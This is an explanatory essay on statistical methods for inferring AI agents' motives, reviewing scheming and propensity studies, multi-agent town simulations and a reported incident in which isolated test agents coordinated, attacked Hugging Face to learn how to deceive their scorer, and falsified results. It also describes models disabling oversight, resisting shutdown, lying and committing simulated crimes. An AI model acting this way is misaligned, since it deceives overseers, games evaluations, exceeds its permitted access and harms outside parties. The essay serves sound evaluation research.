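| The model cannot work out what the trade is worth | Add the calculation to the offer | It accepts if the trade is good |
| The model is obeying a prompt that calls for caution | Remove the instruction | It declines less often |
| The model is playing a wary merchant | Make the same offer without the story | It declines less often |

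These tests are imperfect because one change can have several effects. Adding a calculation to the offer may help a model that could not do the calculation itself, but it may also suggest to an obedient model that the researcher wants it to accept. Behaviour that comes from obedience is still real. If customers often write prompts that call for caution, they will get an agent that declines often, whatever it would do without that instruction. But it would be wrong to report those refusals as a general aversion to risk.

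Actual transcripts contain all these ambiguities. The AI Security Institute published many transcripts from a large experiment, which Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Propensity Inference*. In one scenario, a model reviewed records of other AI agents and had to recommend whether to continue with deployment. Recommending deployment counted as misbehavior if the records showed cheating, but many models had not read all the records.

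In another scenario, Claude Opus 4 sorted messages for a chief executive and dismissed one that called for cancelling the model's own wider rollout. It wrote that the message would reach him anyway, although the system prompt had explained that he rarely looked at dismissed messages. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the model was confused, gave a reason that had nothing to do with its decision, or was trying to mislead anyone who read its reasoning. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised a test, objected to the role-play and refused to take part. The experiment counted this as misbehaviour because the model had not passed on a security alert.

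### Anecdotes about scheming

The choice of explanation is most controversial in research on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, many researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. They collected the most impressive cases and rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

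The psychologist Herb Terrace at first believed that chimpanzees could learn language. He then recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. He also proposed a more mundane explanation, that the animals signed for things they wanted, more or less at random, until they got them. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange.

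Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming, including reliance on striking transcripts, missing control conditions, and words such as "intention" where the evidence supports only a description of behaviour. The prompt is often an obvious alternative explanation. In one experiment they describe, a model was told to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered, and it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows that the model was able to disable the mechanism and would sometimes do so under those instructions, but it is weak evidence that the model had a goal of its own.

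A single transcript can prove that a model's safeguards may fail, and Anthropic's testers recommended using their blackmail scenarios for this purpose. Such a transcript does not support claims about how common the behaviour is or why it occurs.

Obedience also explains some cases less well than others. Summerfield and colleagues mention an experiment in which models sometimes overwrote a command that would have shut them down, even after being told not to. A sceptic can answer that the models had also been told to complete a set of maths problems, and that a model with conflicting instructions may follow the wrong one. To distinguish this explanation from a tendency towards self-preservation, a researcher would need to run the task with and without each instruction.

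Summerfield and colleagues take seriously the possibility that models scheme. They want it studied with better experiments, which would have control conditions, clearer hypotheses and less reliance on anecdotes. *Propensity Inference*, also from the AI Security Institute, cites their criticism and tries to address it.

### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something the people it worked for would not want. For example, a spam filter could hide a security alert about an AI system, and an email assistant could fail to send a message its user had asked it to send. The researchers call such actions "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because "misaligned" would imply that the model's values are the cause.

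They chose 12 features of the situation to switch independently. Four of the scenarios varied all 12, and the other seven left out one to three. Six of the features are "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent that pursues a goal and considers the consequences of its actions.

| Strategic factors | Other factors |
|---|---|
| The system prompt gives the agent a goal | Instructions to avoid unwanted actions |
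| The humans' goals conflict with the agent's | Instructions to act alone or to consult people |
| Someone plans to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions on how to reason |
| People will review the agent's actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| The unsanctioned action would have its intended effect | Date of the scenario |
| Nobody will see the agent's reasoning | Label that marks the reasoning text |

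A program chose each factor separately and at random for each of 628,653 samples from 23 models, so the samples with a threat to the AI had, on average, the same mixture of dates, goals and instructions as the samples without one. A consistent difference between the two groups therefore suggests that the threat caused it. GPT-5 judged whether each sample contained the unsanctioned action.

The statistical model extends the logistic curve to many factors:

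P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. The contributions add up on the log-odds scale, so a factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the starting rate. With b = −3 and all the contributions at zero, the probability is 4.7 per cent, or odds of about 1 to 20. A factor that doubles the odds has c = 0.69 and raises the probability to 9.1 per cent. If the starting rate were 50 per cent, the same factor would raise it to 67 per cent. The value −3 is the centre of the range that Järviniemi and colleagues assumed before seeing the data.

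### Why measure changes

The experiment relies mainly on comparing rates within a scenario, because the rates themselves depended heavily on the scenario. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 89 per cent of samples in one office scenario, and in none of 1,448 samples in another that used the same basic story but a different temptation. The overall figure, 21 per cent of all samples, is also a poor measure of how models behave, because the program was designed to choose provocative settings more often. For example, it included a conflict of goals in 75 per cent of draws.

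Explanations are also easier to tell apart when researchers change the scenario and compare the results. Suppose a model resists shutdown in a scenario that researchers wrote to elicit resistance. It may tend to preserve itself, or it may be so easy to steer that a suitable scenario could make it do almost anything. If the researchers remove only the threat, the first explanation predicts a clear fall in resistance.

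A low rate can be just as ambiguous. A model that rarely interferes with its shutdown may care little about its survival, or it may dislike interfering with any process that people have set up. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the threat does not look like a shutdown procedure. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing situations in which interference would save the model with situations in which it would achieve nothing. Only a model that acts to preserve itself should interfere more when doing so would save it.

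### How tuning a test can create a result

When Järviniemi and colleagues first ran their scenarios, they typically found no unsanctioned behaviour, so they rewrote the scenarios until it appeared. Other researchers do the same. This is a reasonable way to find a weakness, but it can invalidate a later comparison, an error known as circular analysis.

Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario that threatens the model with replacement, but the threat has no effect and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5 per cent in every version. She runs each version 20 times and keeps the one with the most misbehaviour. There is about an 80 per cent chance that this version will have misbehaviour in at least three of its 20 runs by luck alone. She then removes the threat, runs it another 20 times and finds, on average, one case. It looks as though the threat tripled the rate.

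She could expose this error by running the chosen version again with the threat in place. New data would not remove a subtler bias, because she kept only changes that worked alongside the threat, and some of them may work only with that text. If so, removing the threat disrupts a combination she had tuned, as removing any other part might.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each revision on random combinations of the 12 factors and on randomly chosen models, so that no single combination could guide the tuning. This protection was incomplete because their program drew provocative settings more often, so the revisions received more feedback from those settings. They think this has little effect on their main comparisons. They also acknowledge that the finished scenarios are still unusually likely to produce misbehaviour, and that results from them may not apply to ordinary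 use.

### What the factors explained

Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by averaging how much each improved the model's fit to the data on its own and when added to the other group. If the strategic factors alone improved the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50 and both together by 100, then adding the strategic factors to the others would improve the fit by 50 units. The strategic factors' average improvement would be 55 units, or 55 per cent of the total.

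Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 factors explained. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30 and 70 per cent, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues are unsure whether half is a lot. The result is evidence that unsanctioned behaviour is not only a response to instructions and wording. It does not show that half of the behaviour is scheming, because a goal written in the system prompt counts as a strategic factor, and a model may pursue that goal out of obedience.

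Goal conflict had one of the largest effects on unsanctioned behavior, and the effect was greater in more capable models. Much of the increase came from a scenario in which the user asked the model to send an urgent email opposing a planned purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no conflict, but often asked the user to confirm the request first when there was one. Asking counted as unsanctioned because time was short. Without this scenario and three others with similar ambiguities, the effects of goals and goal conflict were much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

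The factor most similar to the trade with guaranteed delivery is whether the unsanctioned action would work. In some samples, for example, a second person was going to check the same records, so hiding a problem would achieve nothing. An agent that misbehaves to get a particular outcome should misbehave less often when it can't get that outcome. The effect was small, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences and responded more to prominent features of the story.

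However, the experiment did not measure whether the models understood that the action would fail. The relevant detail was often a single sentence, whereas threats and conflicts ran over several paragraphs. A model that cared a lot about the outcome but missed the sentence would produce the same small effect. The experiment separates some explanations very well, but it still has the problem of F and G because it varied the facts of the situation and not the models' beliefs about them.

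The equation assumes that each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. Järviniemi and colleagues checked only briefly for exceptions and found nothing significant. In the few combinations of model and scenario where they could test the fit, the 12 factors often explained much less of the predictable variation than an equation that included additional details of the scenario. The 11 scenarios come from only six basic stories, and some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, wrote that they suspected a test.

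Järviniemi and colleagues see a deeper limitation in their lack of an explicit theory of how the models decide. They varied what should matter to a strategic agent, but did not specify what each model believed about its situation or which outcome it was pursuing. They therefore say their work gives no direct evidence on whether models scheme. They are more confident in the effects they found within individual models than in the comparisons between models.

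### Reading motive from the Hugging Face incident

Someone investigating a real incident cannot choose the conditions in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when many of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Three people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish why. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

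OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Judging from their actions alone, the agents might have wanted to steal solutions to their tasks, to harm the company, or to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by interest in the scorer.

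The conclusion draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included their unedited reasoning. The messages show that the attack grew out of earlier joint projects for deceiving the scorer. Many agents were confident that their task was impossible and had found a way to produce the answers the scorer expected, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. Such an agent would have had little use for stolen solutions but would have found information about the scorer valuable.

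As METR understands it, that belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents feared. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts were clearly interested in altering the records of their own actions. An observer who saw only the actions might have concluded that these agents wanted to hide from human supervisors. But in the cases METR saw, the target the agents gave in their reasoning was always the automatic scorer. Evidence about the agents' beliefs therefore changes the interpretation of their actions, as it would for F and G.

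The agents in a joint project may not all share its motive. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the research on cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. We therefore cannot tell from the count of 700 participants how many would have started such an attack themselves.

This evidence avoids one weakness of the research that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, since the agents attacked an outside company without anyone having tuned the test to produce that result. But it depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Experiments by Okcu and colleagues give some support for taking such text seriously, because changing it altered the model's choices, but they used a small model in a maze. METR also had far more text than its team could read and left much of the analysis to AI agents,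 which it describes as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from the data, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts agents had falsified some of the recorded results, apparently only in small trials. Outsiders can check little of this, because OpenAI allowed METR to publish at most thirty original excerpts from the reasoning.

METR is right to word its explanation cautiously. Several kinds of evidence suggest that the agents wanted information about the scorer, but METR could not query the main model, so it could not repeat the episode with one condition changed. A useful test would give the agents a full description of the scorer at the start, inside a closed simulation. If they wanted only that information, they should lose interest in the attack. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether an agent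 would have done something worse in different circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI excluded that question from this investigation.

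## What happens to the evidence when models share a setting

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined a project their peers had started, which an identical agent working alone could not have done. A log from a shared setting records how a model behaved alongside particular other agents, so a researcher comparing models has to work out how much of that behavior was due to the other agents.

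### A model and its company

In the trading version of the grain market, an agent running on model A accepted 12 offers when its three neighbours ran on models B, C and D, and 16 when they also ran on A. The agent's own model was the same both times, so the difference came from its neighbours' models, or from chance if each figure comes from a single run.

Many statistical comparisons assume no interference, which means that one participant's outcome does not depend on the others. Here, that would make Y(A; B, C, D) equal to Y(A; A, A, A) and every other Y that begins with A. The assumption holds in the plain version of the market, where the agents cannot affect one another. It fails for vaccines, because people are less likely to catch measles if their neighbours are vaccinated.

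When the assumption fails, two models with the same disposition can look different. Suppose, for this example only, that all four models accept prices of 11 coins or more and decline lower ones. As buyers, A, B and D always offer 12 coins and C always offers 9, and each agent receives a third of its offers from each neighbour. Agents in a group of four As accept every offer because each is 12 coins, while agents in a group of four Cs accept none because each is 9.

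In the mixed group, A declines the third of its offers that come from C and accepts the rest. C accepts everything, because it never receives its own low offers. A therefore appears more willing to sell than C when each model has a market to itself, but less willing when they share one. Even in a shared market, the models receive offers from different sets of models, because each one deals with every model except itself.

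The observer could correct this error by comparing the models at the same price, but that is much harder once an agent's neighbours have also changed what it remembers, what it owns or whether it is still active.

### Five simulated towns

All of these changes occur in a simulation that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emergence World*. They work at Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses. They ran five towns for 15 days, each with ten agents in the same ten roles and under the same rules. Four of the towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

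An agent constantly loses energy and dies when it has none left. To recharge, it has to be at home and pay credits. It starts with three credits and earns more by describing its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. A thief can take up to ten credits at once. An arsonist can close a building for four hours by setting fire to it, and an agent whose home is burning cannot recharge there. The agents can also vote to remove an agent.

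Any of these acts can change what another agent can do next, and some can kill it. The system prompt also gives agents a reason to fight. It lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", although it adds that physical violence is criminal.

The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a web page with the same title as the paper.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
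|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |

The GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to do what they needed to survive. In the Claude town, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. The mixed town had the most votes and the most disagreement among its agents.

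Even the basic counts are uncertain. In the paper, Akkil and colleagues attribute 237 violations to individual agents in the mixed town, not 352, and neither account explains the difference. The paper's table lists 28 arsons for Flora, an agent in that town, but an appendix lists 56.

The number of surviving agents also affects crime totals. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and the paper suggests that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. Emergence AI says the total levelled off when seven agents died. Dead agents can't commit crimes or be victims of them, so the total would have levelled off even if the survivors' tendencies had not changed.

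### Violation rates alone and in company

Akkil and colleagues divided each model's violations by all its actions, including messages and diary entries.

| Model | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Its agents in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% | Flora, Mira, Anchor |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% | Blackbox, Anvil, Genome |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | Horizon, Spark |
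| Claude | 0% | 0.04% | Kade, Lovely |

Dividing violations by actions makes an agent that writes a lot look more law-abiding. In the mixed town, the three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, and the two Claude agents committed 3 in 8,168. Grok's rate is about 12 times as high per action but only about twice as high per agent (3.3 violations compared with 1.5).

Grok changed the most, falling from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the influence of a "low-violation majority", although elsewhere in the paper they call the same majority "high-violation". "Low-violation" describes most of the agents, since eight of the ten committed only 21 violations between them. Grok agents may well have fought less because fewer of their neighbours fought back.

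But the roles also differ between the two towns. Grok's rate in its own town averages all ten roles, whereas in the mixed town Grok had only three: the intelligence specialist, the capability architect and the scientist. The roles could matter a great deal. The conflict mediator's description, for example, recommends "physical confrontations", and in the Grok town the agent with that role was in a fight on the first day. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

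Akkil and colleagues argue that the rates depend on the model, not the role. In their example, the risk researcher Kade had a rate of 3.6 per cent on Grok and 0.07 per cent on Claude. But the Grok version lived among copies of Grok, while the Claude version lived in the mixed town. Because the model and its neighbours both differed, the example cannot show how much of the gap is due to the model.

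The Grok town also lasted only about four days, while the mixed town ran for all 15. If Grok agents fight most at the beginning, their average rate of fighting would be lower over a longer record, whichever models they lived with.

### The reflection problem

Even if the mixed town did make the Grok agents more peaceful, we could not tell how from the rates. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described what he called the reflection problem, a general difficulty in explaining why members of a group behave alike. They may be responding to the others' behavior or to the others' characteristics, or they may have been similar to begin with or live in the same conditions. An observer who knows nothing about mirrors has a similar difficulty when she sees a man and his reflection move together, because she cannot tell which one causes the other to move.

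Suppose the number of violations y that an agent commits depends on how aggressive its own model is (z), how aggressive the models in its group are on average (z̄), and how many violations the group commits on average (ȳ):

y = a + b·ȳ + c·z̄ + d·z

Here b is the response to what the others do, such as hitting back. The response to what they are like is c, for example if an agent behaves worse after reading hostile messages even when nobody attacks it. Averaging the equation over the whole group gives ȳ = (a + (c + d)·z̄) / (1 − b). Putting this back into the first equation gives

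y = a/(1 − b) + [(c + bd)/(1 − b)]·z̄ + d·z

With enough groups, the observer can estimate d and the whole term in square brackets, but she cannot separate b from c. If d is 1, the bracket equals 1 when b is 0.5 and c is 0, and also when b is 0 and c is 1. More groups of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the bracket.

The difference matters for making the town safer. If b is 0.5, a rule that directly prevents one violation also prevents about one more, because the violations it would have provoked don't happen either. If b is 0, the rule prevents only one. In practice the observer does not know z either. Grok's rate in its own town is a poor measure of its aggressiveness, because copies of Grok were provoking each other there.

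Unlike averages, a log records the order of events. On the first day in the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora back. By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations. The sequence suggests that they provoked each other, but they all ran on the same model, so the shared weights could also explain why so many were ready to fight.

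### Whether the Claude agents drifted

Akkil and colleagues use the term "normative drift" for the idea that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Their main example is Claude, which committed no violations in its own town and three in the mixed one.

Kade committed all three violations. Flora had been burning buildings since the fourth day, and had burned Kade's home and the public library twice each. On the tenth day, Kade listed these fires in a message that the log records as intimidation, then stole from Flora twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent in the town, committed no violations.

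Three acts by one agent are very little evidence of a change. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. If violations occurred independently and at the same rate in both towns, Kade would have had about a one in four chance of committing none in the Claude town. The other nine agents there also committed none, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Kade's three acts were part of one quarrel, so it is fairer to count them as one episode in the 8,168 actions that Claude agents took in the mixed town. If each agent in the Claude town took about as many actions as Kade, and episodes occurred at the same rate, there would have been about an 11 per cent chance of seeing none.

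The count also depends on whether intimidation is a violation. According to the paper, its table of violations covers punches, thefts and arson, yet Kade's total of three includes the threat. Without the threat, the total would be two. Punching, theft and arson are labelled illegal or criminal in their tool descriptions, but the instructions for intimidation have no similar label.

If Kade's behavior really changed, its tendencies may have shifted over time, as the word "drift" suggests, or they may have stayed the same in a new situation. A model may be disposed to retaliate after someone has burned its home twice, and still live peacefully in a town without arson. The log from the Claude town contains no arson, so it can't show how Claude responds to it. The mixed town's log fits retaliation somewhat better than a general decline in standards, since both thefts were from the agent that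 had burned Kade's home. Akkil and colleagues themselves call the violations "retaliatory" in their detailed account of the episode.

Retaliation would still be a response to the other models, and a business that deploys Claude alongside other firms' agents would want to know about it. It would, however, call for a different remedy than new norms would. Removing the arsonist should be enough if Kade only retaliates, but if Kade has picked up new norms, it may carry them into its next group.

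### Three agents on one model

The records of the three Gemini agents are another reason to be careful about attributing an agent's behaviour to the other agents around it. All three ran on the same model in the same town, but Flora committed 114 violations, Mira 102 and Anchor 3. Anchor also took far fewer actions, roughly 500 judging from its published rate, while Mira took more than 3,000. Violations per action still differed, at 7.8 per cent for Flora, 3.1 for Mira and 0.6 for Anchor.

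Flora's rate is 13 times Anchor's, whereas Gemini's overall rate fell only from 5.3 per cent in its own town to 4.2 per cent in the mixed one. Roles may explain part of the gap, though not in an obvious way, since Anchor, the most peaceful of the three, was the conflict mediator, whose description recommends physical confrontations. Chance events early in the run could also have mattered, because each agent keeps its own memories, friendships and grudges. With only one agent in each role, an observer cannot separate the effect of the role from that of the agent's history.

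The same is true of Kade and Lovely. If three agents running on the same model can differ this much in one town, the difference between zero violations and three is weak evidence about Claude.

### Checking accusations of deception

Some misconduct, such as lying, consists only of words and has no dedicated tool, so Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns and flag possible lies. They then checked the flags against the records of credits, votes and actions.

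| Town | Confirmed | Wrong | Impossible to check | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 from declared experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |

In the usual lie, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, although the records showed that it still had some. The 11 flags set aside in the Claude town came from experiments in which agents spread false claims on purpose to see how the others would react.

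The Claude and mixed towns had almost the same number of flags, 29 and 28, but fewer than half of the mixed town's flags were correct when checked. Some of the wrong flags there and in the other violent towns were true complaints about theft or arson that the labelling model mistook for inventions. Such complaints can be true only where these crimes happen, so the other models in a town affected the accuracy of the labels as well as how the agents behaved. An error rate estimated in one town would therefore not have been right for another.

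By this measure, the Claude agents behaved better in the mixed town. Kade and Lovely told none of the confirmed lies there, whereas the Claude town had more confirmed lies than any other. Someone who looked only at lying could argue for good influence as convincingly as for drift. The evidence is just as thin, because the 29 flags in the Claude town come from only about six episodes, and two agents could easily have had none by chance.

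Akkil and colleagues attribute 10 of the mixed town's 12 confirmed lies to Gemini agents, but they also say that all three flags against Grok agents were confirmed, which would bring the total to 13. They also warn that the labelling model belongs to the same family as the agents in the Gemini town and may have missed some of their lies.

### From one agent to a trait of the model

The paper's table shows violations by one of the two Claude agents, three in all, but accounts of the study for a wider audience generalized from Kade's quarrel to Claude agents as a group. Emergence AI, the company behind the experiment, did this first. It wrote that "Claude-based agents" adopted intimidation and theft when placed with agents built on other models, and suggested that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study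 finds* also referred to Claude agents in the plural. For the Anadolu news agency, Donmez (2026), in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI*, wrote that Claude agents "began engaging in theft, coercion, and other misconduct".

Fortune made the opposite simplification. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, treated each town's crime total as a property of its model, under a headline that calls Claude "the safest". The article mentions neither Kade's violations nor the lies in the Claude town. The 683 crimes were committed by ten copies of Gemini living together for 15 days under rules that reward dominance. That total may reflect something about Gemini, but it does not measure how many crimes a Gemini agent would commit among other models.

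Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers say the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct traits. That may partly explain the behavior of Kade, who first broke the rules on the tenth day, but it does not fit the Grok town, where the fighting began within hours.

The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that agents became "less predictable" when placed among agents built on other models. The published figures cannot support this, because predictability depends on how much the results vary when the experiment is repeated, and the paper reports only one run of each town.

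### Clones that talk and clones that write alone

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) describes a different experiment, which measured the effect of interaction with proper repetition. Each group had eight agents, all running on one Qwen model with the same system prompt. The agents discussed how to divide a budget, which was a community grant of 10 million dollars in one scenario (Greenfield) and 5 million dollars to help a company adopt AI in the other (Riverton).

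Before and after the discussion, each agent filled in a short personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The agent rated ten statements from 1 to 5, which gave it a score for each of five traits, such as extraversion. Zheng and colleagues calculated an agent's drift by adding up how far its five scores had moved in either direction. In one Riverton run, an agent's extraversion fell from 3.5 to 2.5 and its agreeableness from 4 to 3.5, while the other three scores stayed the same, so its drift was 1.5.

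Some agents received a private brief, a short document that favoured certain uses of the money. In the main condition, half of the agents had one brief and half had another. Over 30 rounds, the agents talked in pairs, always with an agent that had the same brief. The table gives the average drift in this condition and four others.

| Condition | Runs per scenario | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
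| Briefs and 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs and 30 rounds of writing alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Conversation without briefs | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| Neither | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

In a further condition, all the agents had the same brief and could talk to anyone. This changed both the briefs and the grouping at once, so Zheng and colleagues draw no conclusion from it about who should talk to whom.

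Agents with neither briefs nor conversation still drifted by about one point, because a model that samples its answers at random rarely gives the same ones twice. A drift score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another condition. With the briefs held constant, conversation added 0.917 points in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton, or about 0.18 points per trait. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with the randomness switched off, agents that had only read the briefs gave exactly the same answers before and after. Agents that had talked still drifted by 1.23 and 1.09 points, so random sampling alone does not explain the effect.

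But 30 rounds of conversation also give an agent a long history of its own writing. To separate this from the influence of partners, Zheng and colleagues had other agents write alone for 30 rounds. They gave these agents the same briefs and the same number of model calls, and told them not to imagine another person. Writing alone added 0.688 points in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, about three-quarters of the effect of conversation.

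The remaining differences between conversation and solitary writing were 0.230 and 0.200 points, and both could be due to chance. With so few runs, the 95 per cent intervals extend to about half a point, so partners may still have had a real effect. The evidence that partners influenced the agents' wording is better. Within each group that talked, the agents' statements about the budget became more alike relative to the other group's, while the statements of solitary writers did not. Some of this similarity may only be vocabulary picked up in conversation.

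The paper's title overemphasizes the word "social". The experiment clearly shows that a long history changes a model's answers, but it gives much weaker evidence that the history has to include other agents. In the towns, Kade also had a long history after ten days, and the comparison with the Claude town does not separate the effects of that history from those of Flora's fires.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. In later tests with other models, conversation added 1.65 and 1.29 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but only 0.11 and 0.003 for GPT-4.1-mini. Some members of a mixed group might therefore change a lot while others hardly change. The experiment did not test this, because every group consisted of copies of one model. It also measured answers to a questionnaire, not actions, and a model that rates itself as less agreeable after a long discussion will not necessarily decline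 more trades or burn more houses.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

Ten agents that share a run provide less information than ten agents in separate runs, and a standard formula shows how much less. If a study has n observations in all, with m of them in each run, its effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

ρ is the correlation between observations from the same run. A run of ten agents counts as ten independent observations if the agents are independent (ρ = 0) and as one if they all behave alike (ρ = 1). If ρ is 0.5, the run counts as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent observations. Adding agents to the run hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2. Five such runs would give about 9.

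The formula reduces the effective sample size even more when the observations are single actions. If the correlation between any two of the 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents in the mixed town were only 0.01, those actions would provide about as much information as 99 independent ones.

The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and the correlation can be much lower. Zheng and colleagues estimated values between −0.079 and 0.129 for their drift scores. At 0.129, 40 agents in runs of eight provide as much information as 21 independent agents. That highest value came from a condition in which the agents never talked, so there is little sign in these scores that conversation made agents in the same run more alike. But the scores ignore the direction of each change, so two agents that changed in opposite ways can score alike, and estimates from five or eight runs are imprecise. It was still sensible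 to treat each run as one observation in the main analysis, because the agents in a run shaped each other's histories. The correlation may also be higher for other measures, such as violence.

Estimating ρ requires more than one run, because the estimate compares how much the agents differ within a run with how much the runs differ from one another.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of conversation by comparing whole runs, which in Greenfield meant eight with conversation and five without. If conversation had no effect, the labels "with" and "without" would be arbitrary, and there are 1,287 ways to assign them to the 13 runs. Only the actual assignment gives a difference as large as the one observed, so the probability of such a result by chance (the p-value) is 1 in 1,287, or about 0.0008.

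The same test is useless for the published results of *Emergence World*. The observer has only one run of the Grok town and one of the mixed town to compare. She can assign the two labels in two ways, and both give a difference of the same size, so the p-value is 1 however large the difference is. The thousands of actions in each log don't change this, because the test assigns labels to whole runs.

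Akkil and colleagues largely accept this. They present the results as illustrations of what can happen in such towns, make no statistical claims about which model is better, and say that their observations don't show what caused the differences. They also note that all the towns had the same ten roles and that they chose the models partly for their low cost, so each developer's best model might behave differently.

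The researchers ran each configuration several times and report that the exact numbers varied but the general outcome of each town stayed the same. This is some evidence that the Grok town's collapse was not a fluke. It is weaker evidence about Kade, because a quarrel between two agents could be missing from the next run without changing the general outcome. The published figures and logs cover one run per town, which the researchers selected as representative. Comparing two towns with four runs each would allow 70 ways of assigning the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be about 0.03.

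## Separating a model's own tendency from its partners' influence

*Emergence World* does not separate a model's own tendency from its neighbours' influence. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance whom each model will meet. They can give every model the same scripted partners, place one model at a time in a fixed group, let every model meet every other, or assign models to groups and roles at random.

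### Scripted partners

A script is a fixed rule that determines the partner's moves. The researcher writes the rule, tests every model against it in many fresh runs, and compares what the models do. The fixed schedule of offers in SILICA's ultimatum game was the simplest kind of script.

Much of this work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating score more than two who keep defecting.

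In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, play ten rounds against each of four scripts. One script always cooperates, one always defects and one chooses at random. The fourth, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the model's previous move. Each model also plays against a copy of itself, and every condition has 30 runs.

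A scripted partner behaves identically towards every model if its script ignores what the model does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used 13 scripts and argues that they make the partner's behaviour identical for every model. But tit-for-tat responds to the model's moves, so the same rule cooperates ten times with a model that always cooperates and only once with a model that always defects. A model's overall rate of cooperation with tit-for-tat therefore partly reflects reactions that the model itself provoked.

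Calculating a model's cooperation rate separately for each kind of previous move by its partner reduces this problem. Across ten games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner had defected. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1 and 1.0 per cent, so its partner's last move made almost no difference.

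Scripts can also help with the reflection problem, because the researcher controls what the partner does. If a scripted neighbour burned a house on the fourth day in some runs and never in others, the difference between the runs would show how Claude responds to arson.

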